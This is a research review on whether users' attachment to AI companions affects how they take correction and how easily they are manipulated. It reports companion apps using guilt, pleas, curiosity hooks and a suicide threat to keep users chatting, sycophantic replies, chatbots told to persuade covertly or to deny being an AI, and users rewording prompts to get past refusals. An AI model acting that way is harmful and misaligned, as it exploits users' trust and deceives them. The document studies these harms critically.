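The argument that a bond helps users accept correction relies on **intellectual humility**, the awareness that one's knowledge is limited and one's beliefs may be wrong. People who feel secure may have less need to defend themselves and so find it easier to admit a mistake.

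Harry Reis and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in three experiments and a diary study, which Reis summarises in *The Interpersonal Side Of Intellectual Humility* (Science Trends). To make some participants feel understood and valued, the researchers asked them to recall a time when someone close had been responsive to them, or to list two kind things their partner had done that week. Other participants recalled an unresponsive partner or were asked to list ten kind things. Most people cannot think of ten, which can make them wonder whether their partner appreciates them.

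Those who felt understood had less inflated views of themselves. They rated themselves less far above the average student and claimed less of the credit for household chores. After researchers showed them the answer to a trivia question, they were also less likely to say they would have known it. In the diary study, students said they were more open to opposing opinions on days when they felt that people around them understood and appreciated them.

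The trivia experiment comes closest to testing correction, because accepting a correction involves admitting that you would have got the answer wrong. But no participant's partner told them they were wrong. The study shows that feeling understood puts people in a better frame of mind for correction, but we can only guess that they would then accept it from the person who understands them.

Some later work suggests that people's intellectual humility depends partly on whom they are dealing with. In a conference poster, *A Tri-Factor Model of Relationship-Specific Intellectual Humility*, Davis, Lemay and colleagues (2025) studied 498 people and found that the same person can be humbler in one relationship than in another. Respect for the partner, care and a sense of safety went with more humility. In *Conversations for Change* (Thorson, Beck and colleagues, 2023), 937 people had four weekly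 guided conversations with someone new. The Social Interaction Lab (2024) reports that their humility rose over that time, especially if they felt close to their partner. The researchers didn't assign that closeness, so people who were already becoming more open may also have warmed to their partners more.

Intellectual humility could also help the woman outside the chat. *Intellectual humility is reliably associated with constructive responses to conflict* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports that people with more of it responded more constructively to conflicts with friends, family and colleagues. This is an association and may not be causal, but if a bond with an assistant did make her humbler, her sister might benefit.

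How an assistant points out a mistake may matter as much as the user's attachment. OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, reports that early attempts to make people humbler by showing them the limits of their knowledge seemed to backfire because people became defensive. More recent work suggests that showing people their mistakes can help if they also get a chance to affirm that it is all right to have been wrong. The third reply to the woman takes a similar approach, reassuring her about the relationship while keeping the point about her sister.

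### Why flattery did not have this effect

The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found no gain in humility among users of a sycophantic assistant, although such users feel very well understood. If anything, they were slightly more inclined to rate themselves above the people in their own lives (0.11 standard deviations, p = 0.08), though this difference may be chance. Reis's experiments would predict greater humility, so the trial suggests that feeling understood is not enough to produce it.

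The results may differ because the two teams made different comparisons. Reis's team compared people who felt understood with people it had led to feel neglected or unsure of their partner's appreciation. The trial's comparison group had a neutral assistant, which gave them little reason to feel neglected. If neglect makes people inflate themselves and feeling understood only prevents this, the two results are consistent. A bond with an assistant would then help most with users who feel neglected by everyone else.

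Another possible explanation is that agreement doesn't provide the kind of understanding that helps people admit faults. It is easier to admit a fault to a friend who knows your faults and likes you anyway, but the sycophantic version mostly told people they had no fault to admit. An assistant that warmly acknowledged a person's feelings and then disagreed with her plan might do more for humility, but the trial was not designed to test this.

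It did include the challenging version, which the researchers made by inserting a hidden exchange where the user appeared to ask the AI to criticise their reasoning. People who had this version felt less understood than those who had the sycophantic one, found the conversations less helpful and felt worse afterwards. They were also less certain of their views, which is a good result if their reasoning had flaws, but they had weaker intentions to act on the AI's advice.

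Criticism seems to make people less sure of themselves without making them more willing to take the critic's advice, which is a problem for anyone who wants assistants to disagree more. However, the challenging version looked for flaws whatever people said, rather than correcting only what needed correcting, as a good adviser would. Some of its advice may therefore not have been worth following.

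About 84% of those assigned to an AI completed all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the versions. They received a bonus for finishing, so this shows only that people will tolerate a critical assistant when paid to. Emotional well-being also did not differ between the versions.

### Users who want to be challenged

Some people with strong bonds say they value disagreement. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 43 people in close relationships with an AI, interviewed 13, and analysed more than 41,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about such relationships. Three people said that being "called out" by their companion was a milestone. Others felt that a companion had more of a mind of its own when it expressed its own opinions. Resolving disagreements also seemed to deepen some relationships, and therapists similarly claim that repairing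 a rift with a client can strengthen their relationship.

These users may value being called out partly because it makes the companion seem real. If so, they could enjoy the disagreement without changing their minds. But a few reported large changes in belief under a companion's influence, including one who had left a religion. People will disagree about whether leaving a religion is a successful correction, but it suggests that companions can do more than confirm what users already think.

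Three people are very few, and the study recruited mainly from communities of people with AI companions, so users who deleted the app early on, soon after their companion criticized them, would be unlikely to take part.

Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *I wanted it to feel more personal*, asked 169 people in the United States and Britain why they had customised an AI, for instance by giving it standing instructions on how to behave. People could give several reasons. About 19% wanted more pushback, such as honest criticism or help staying on track, and 40% wanted emotional support or companionship. One person who wanted pushback wrote, "I didn't want it to always be telling me it's okay."

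Users who ask for pushback are probably a small minority. Of the 1,071 people who started the survey, the researchers screened out 858, mostly because they had not clearly customised an AI in a lasting way. The 19% who asked for pushback were about 32 people, or 3% of everyone who started. Many of them may have wanted criticism of their work rather than their conduct, since 89% of participants used their AI for practical help and only 26% for more social purposes.

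Asking for criticism is also easier than receiving it. The woman might calmly tell her assistant in January to be honest with her, then feel betrayed in May when it is. Still, she would have agreed to what Bordin calls a task, and the assistant could then remind her of it when she objected. But this works only if the model follows the instruction, and one participant in Skjuve and colleagues' study complained that the AI kept agreeing with everything after being told to stop.

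### When an update changes the assistant

So far, the woman has been talking to the same assistant she has known for months. But developers also update assistants to make them less agreeable, and an attached user may then feel that the assistant disagreeing with her is no longer her companion.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), an article for Harvard University, describes how De Freitas and his colleagues studied two such updates. In February 2023 Replika removed erotic roleplay, and some users took the sudden change as a romantic rejection. The other update was the launch of GPT-5, which led to the protests described earlier. The researchers classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update.

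| | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Loss-related posts that mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | about 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | about 15% |

People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The researchers counted mentions of mental health, including words such as "depressed", but did not assess anyone clinically. People who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably heavier users than most. De Freitas expects average users to react too, but less strongly.

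These figures do not measure how people take correction, because Replika removed a feature and GPT-5 differed from the older model in many ways besides how often it agreed. Some of the anger may have been about losing a familiar tool. The grief does show how much users' reactions depend on whether they think the same companion is still speaking. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the Replika update, found that many users felt their companion's identity had ended, and that this perception predicted mourning. According to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026), people make sense of such a loss partly through how human they consider the companion and whether they think the change is final.

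Whether a bond helps with correction at all could depend on where the woman thinks the disagreement comes from. Five months of trust may make her more willing to accept a correction if she believes it comes from her assistant. But if she believes a company has changed her assistant, that trust no longer supports the correction, because she can stay loyal to the companion she remembers and dismiss what the new version says.

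Participants in a study by Lee and colleagues generally blamed the company, rather than their companion, for model changes and safety restrictions. One spoke of the company refusing "to let him speak", and another described the companion as "lobotomized". Several suspected that the restrictions existed to protect the company from liability. A user who holds that view can attribute any unwelcome safety message to the company without considering whether the message is right.

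People also found ways around the changes. Some reworded their messages to avoid refusals, and others moved their companion to another company's model by copying its instructions and stored memories. Rewording is especially worrying because a user who learns which subjects bring unwelcome replies may keep talking to the assistant but stop mentioning those subjects, leaving it with less information about what is wrong.

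Unlike the users who objected, one participant was pleased that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic" and thought the new model had made the companion more emotionally intelligent. This person seems to have seen the change as growth in the same companion, so an update that makes an assistant more candid can leave the bond intact. Developers might make this more likely by keeping the assistant's familiar manner while having it agree less often, though none of these studies tested that.

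### Whether people tire of disagreement

A user who accepts one correction might stop listening after the tenth. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this, but its participants had no bond with the AI.

The analysis covered 455 people who each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to take. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. In the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen, so accepting its advice meant giving up one's own answer. The AI had advised one group on every earlier decision but had given the other group no advice on two of them. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

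The researchers call the 115 participants who rated their financial skills most highly experts. These participants accepted the final advice 38% of the time if the AI had always advised them and 53% of the time if it had sometimes stayed silent. For everyone else, the rates were 73% and 68%.

Experts stopped listening to the constantly advising AI, which also disagreed with them more, but Wolczynski and colleagues found no sign that irritation at the disagreement was the reason. Among the 55 or so experts in that group, those who had met more disagreement were no less likely to accept the final advice. Acceptance fell during the session, but if anything it fell further among those who had met less disagreement. The researchers think the effort of weighing every recommendation wore people down, and experts did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes stayed silent.

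This is mildly encouraging for anyone who worries that an honest assistant will lose users. However, 55 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and these experts were not attached users. They had talked with the AI for about 15 minutes about invented financial problems, so they had no relationship to lose by disagreeing with it.

Confident participants were the hardest to persuade, whatever their real ability. The woman may resemble them, because most people believe they know their own sister well. If the same holds for family quarrels, an assistant might do better to save its objections for decisions that matter, such as cutting off the relative who looks after her daughter, than to comment on every unfair remark she makes. But staying silent about a false belief can look like approval.

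### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment testing whether a bond with an AI makes people more or less likely to accept its corrections. Researchers would have to build rapport between the AI and some users but not others, have it correct both groups, and compare how many in each accept the correction.

A few studies cover part of how attached users take disagreement and correction. In *Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (2026), people imagined chatting with a customer-service AI that either made small talk about the flu season before helping them or went straight to business. The small talk backfired, but a few friendly lines in an imagined chat hardly make a bond, and the AI had nothing to correct. In Google DeepMind's five-day trial, closeness and willingness to follow the chatbot's advice rose together, but the study did not look separately at advice that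 contradicted what people already believed. In the three-week trial, the AI did challenge people, but it began doing so in the first conversation, before any bond could form.

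## Whether a bond makes users easier to manipulate

Suppose the woman tells her assistant that she is going to bed, and it answers, "Already? I was about to tell you something about your sister." The reply keeps her in the app after she had decided to sleep, which benefits a company that earns more when people stay longer. It does this without endorsing anything she believes.

**Manipulation** here means getting a person to do something that serves someone else's aim by misleading her or exploiting her feelings instead of giving her honest reasons. The aim may be a company's, an advertiser's or a criminal's, and the chatbot needs no motive of its own. Manipulation differs from harmful validation, which agrees with a view the user already holds, because it steers her towards something she did not ask for, such as another half hour of conversation or a lawyer who pays the company for recommendations.

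A bond could matter for manipulation even if it added nothing to the effect of validation. The woman can often resist manipulation just by sticking to her plan to go to bed, whereas resisting validation requires her to doubt something she would like to believe. The manipulator therefore has to give her a reason to change her plan, and a relationship may be a good reason.

Most of the relevant experiments measure persuasion, which is broader, since it includes changing someone's mind by honest argument.

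### What a bond gives a manipulator

A person who likes an assistant may check its claims less carefully. The woman might call a lawyer her assistant suggested without looking them up first, though she would probably look up one she had seen in an advertisement.

A bond can also make refusal feel unkind. In attachment theory, one system makes people seek comfort when they are distressed, and another, the caregiving system, makes them comfort others who are distressed. A companion that claims to be lonely appeals to the caregiving system. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture". A user who leaves then loses a source of comfort and also abandons a companion that seems to need her. De Freitas suspects that especially vulnerable users include adolescents and older people who have lost family or pets and have few others to look after. Knox and colleagues also say that users' protectiveness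 towards a companion can lead to harm.

De Freitas also makes the untested prediction that feeling responsible for an AI will help explain why some users see less of other people, beyond what the comfort they get from it explains.

Finally, people tell a confidant what they are afraid of. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, disclosure rose alongside closeness, and the woman's assistant already has the dates of the custody hearings. It is less clear how much this information helps a persuader. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had personal information about its audience. Argyle (2025) tested four AI strategies for political persuasion to examine tailored messages and interactive discussion. All four changed attitudes, but this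 alone does not show that tailoring helps.

Familiarity might also protect people. Someone who knows how her assistant normally talks may notice when it starts to push a product. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people followed a deceptive model less often as the questions went on, but kept following a truthful one at about the same rate. Those who had resisted the deceptive model once were much less likely to follow it later. The participants had no bond with the model, but the result suggests that repeated contact can lead to distrust as well as trust.

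### Replies to a goodbye

The best-known evidence on companion apps comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025). They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots rather than just closing the app. Across three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a goodbye, and the share was over half among some of the longest conversations. The most engaged users therefore give an app the most opportunities to talk them out of leaving.

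The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations on each app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies to the goodbye (37.4%) were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59.0% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies. The rate across all six apps was 31%.

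The apps gave these replies after only four exchanges, so a bond does not have to form first. The audit cannot show whether anyone designed the replies or they emerged from training.

To test whether such replies work, the team had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied in one of six ways, and people could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

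| Jessie's reply | Further messages | Further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user was leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea not to abandon it | 0.93 | 42 |

The widely quoted figure of "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages people sent after the hint. It is so large partly because hardly anyone wrote anything after a neutral goodbye. The hint extended conversations by about 80 seconds.

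Many of the extra messages were attempts to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75.4% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. In 42.8% the person was polite, and one participant reassured the pleading chatbot that it had been "more than enough".

According to the participants' own ratings, the hint worked by making them curious. Several of the other replies kept them writing by making them angry. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people kept writing. Of the five tactics, the plea ("I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!") relies most on a relationship, and it kept people in the conversation for the shortest time. One participant answered, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

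De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter, because people usually feel guilty towards someone they are close to, and these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. After five months, they might find the same joke much harder to make.

### Ten more minutes of conversation

The same team ran the only direct test of whether such tactics work better on people who have known the chatbot longer. In it, 1,160 people talked to the chatbot for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and it replied either neutrally or with the hint. The hint again kept people talking, and it worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15.

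This result is fairly precise. The hint's effect on the number of messages was about 21 times its standard error. With groups of equal size, the extra effect of a longer conversation has a standard error twice as large, like the moderator effects in the three-week trial. As a share of the hint's own effect, the margin of error is therefore

1.96 × 2 / 21 ≈ 0.19

So the ten extra minutes are unlikely to have made the hint more than about a fifth stronger or weaker.

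But ten minutes is a weak measure of attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a week of short daily conversations added only about two points out of 100 to people's sadness at parting, so ten minutes would add less than one. De Freitas and colleagues also did not ask participants how close they felt to the chatbot, so we don't know whether the people who talked longer felt closer to it.

The experiment also tested a tactic that relies on curiosity, which does not require a relationship. A stranger on a train can make someone turn round by saying "before you go". A plea would have been a better test, because a bond should matter most for tactics that rely on guilt. De Freitas and colleagues accept that much longer or more intimate conversations might strengthen such tactics. So the experiment is good evidence that manipulation through curiosity works without a bond, but it provides almost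 no evidence about whether a bond strengthens manipulation through guilt.

A bond could also change whether people recognise a tactic. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of Jessie's replies and rated the fictional company behind it. The plea and the grabbed arm made them more inclined to stop using the app and warn others about it. The hint did neither, although people rated it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A later summary of the research, Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

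Most people will find it creepy to read a chatbot begging a stranger. A user attached to her own chatbot might take the same begging as a sign that it had missed her. If so, she would lose her main defence against the tactic, which is finding it creepy, though no one has tested this.

### People who already have a bond

None of these experiments recruited people because they had a bond with an AI companion. According to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their Replika.

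For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young people who had been in AI romances, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. AI companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

These chats show that attached users receive guilt appeals much stronger than Jessie's. They don't show how much harder a bond makes such appeals to refuse, because the study had no comparison group. It probably also missed people who deleted the app at the first plea.

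In romance-baiting scams, criminals build a relationship with the victim over weeks or months before they propose a fake investment, presumably because they believe a request on the first day would be less likely to work. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated this process with 22 volunteers. Each volunteer texted for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was a trained person, and the other was a language model instructed to deny being an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

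The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner, and 46% did what it asked, compared with 18% for the human. This fits the idea that a stronger bond makes people more compliant. However, the AI recommended a productivity tool and the human a puzzle game, so some people may just have preferred the productivity tool. Every request also followed a week of conversation, so the study cannot show how much that week contributed. The difference amounts to only about six people. Finally, attached users of companion apps know that they are talking to a machine.

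Kirk and colleagues are keeping their persuasion results for a separate paper. Those results could provide better evidence, since their trial used random assignment to raise attachment.

### Earlier work with robots

Before chatbots ran on large language models, researchers were already studying whether rapport makes machines more persuasive. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) reviews some of these studies. One found that small talk and self-disclosure built rapport that could be useful for persuasion. In another, more sociable users were more inclined to adopt an artificial agent's opinions.

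In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer because everyone else in the room had given it. Several teams repeated these experiments with robots in place of the other people. One team found no significant conformity. Another, using a different version of the task, found that people conformed to a group of robots. In a third study, children went along with the robots while adults tended to resist. Sasaki and Inaba think the quality of the interaction and the social relationship may explain why the results differ. These older studies used much simpler machines, so they are a poor guide to how strongly a current assistant could influence someone.

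Sasaki and Inaba ran their own experiment with GPT-4.1 and 480 people in Japan. An AI tried to persuade each participant to eat better. For three quarters of them, a second AI called Yuu followed the conversation and raised doubts. Before that, some participants had a friendly five-turn chat with Yuu about a topic such as exercise or sleep.

Attitudes changed most when people had chatted with Yuu beforehand and Yuu then agreed with the persuader. They changed less when Yuu had chatted with people but stayed unconvinced. A manipulator might therefore benefit from using a friendly AI that seems to be on the user's side and is persuaded before the user is. But every group in which Yuu stayed unconvinced had the friendly chat, so the experiment can't show whether the chat also made Yuu's doubts more influential. The chat was also only five turns of small talk, which falls far short of attachment.

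### Persuasion without a bond

Chatbots have easily influenced strangers in recent experiments, so a bond can hardly be necessary. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better than the rest.

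| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

Conversation alone made little difference, but instructing the chatbot to persuade nearly tripled the rate compared with the search engine. The warning and labels lowered the rate by less than 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Without the warning and labels, only 22.3% of people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias.

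The stakes were low, since most people have no firm plans about which free book to take. The woman would probably be harder to push towards a particular lawyer. Still, the experiment casts doubt on whether labelling advertisements in a chat would protect attached users, because labels did little even for people with no fondness for the chatbot.

Moral judgements are harder to change. Teng and colleagues had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and others with a chatbot that avoided morality. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated the act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight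 after the chatbot argued for leniency, and were 6.8 at the follow-up. When it argued for strictness, which it did with only 26 people, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. Ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations.

Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, some of the change could be regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to be less extreme the second time. The neutral conversations are an imperfect check on this because the acts discussed in them already had average ratings near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the ratings did not differ significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up.

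People liked the two chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing, so greater liking does not explain why only one of them changed minds. The study did not compare people who liked the persuasive chatbot a lot with people who didn't, so liking could still make a persuasive chatbot more effective.

A persuader may not need people's trust. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked to chatbots that asked for charitable donations in different styles. People who had a pessimistic chatbot felt worse and found it less trustworthy and less competent, yet they tended to give more. But across all the chatbots, people who trusted theirs more also gave more. Trust and low mood may both lead people to give, so a manipulator could succeed by making someone feel bad.

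### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

If arguments are mainly what persuades people, an AI's pleasant manner may affect how a conversation feels more than what people come to believe. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) examined both in spoken conversations in *The AI's Poker Face*. They randomly assigned 616 people in Britain to talk about feminism with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes or to record their own views without an AI. They instructed the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far, to maintain that it had not gone far enough, or to take no particular stance.

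On a scale from 0 to 10, the "not far enough" version moved people 0.96 points towards its view, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points the other way. Even the version with no assigned stance moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". This is persuasion without validation, since people who initially disagreed with the "not far enough" version moved furthest.

A second model then labeled a conversation sycophantic if GPT-4o reinforced the person's opinion or softened its objections so much that they posed no real challenge. Sycophancy had no detectable link with how far people's opinions moved, but it was associated with a stronger feeling that the AI shared their views, a better mood and a belief that the AI had been persuasive.

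If this holds for attachment, a warm, accommodating assistant would feel convincing, but its arguments would determine what the user ends up thinking. That fits the earlier result that a friendly tone did not make approval more persuasive. But the evidence is thin, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. The estimated link between sycophancy and opinion change is −0.05 points, with an interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.4, so the effect could be as large as that of the "too far" version. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random, so GPT-4o may have been more accommodating with some kinds of people than with others.

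A bond might instead help a manipulator by bringing people back. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI drew more real donations than professional canvassers, but its influence faded. In two of the experiments, its effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 at a later follow-up. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, it had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A charity's chatbot may talk to a stranger only once, but the woman opens her app most evenings, so it can repeat a suggestion after the effect has worn off.
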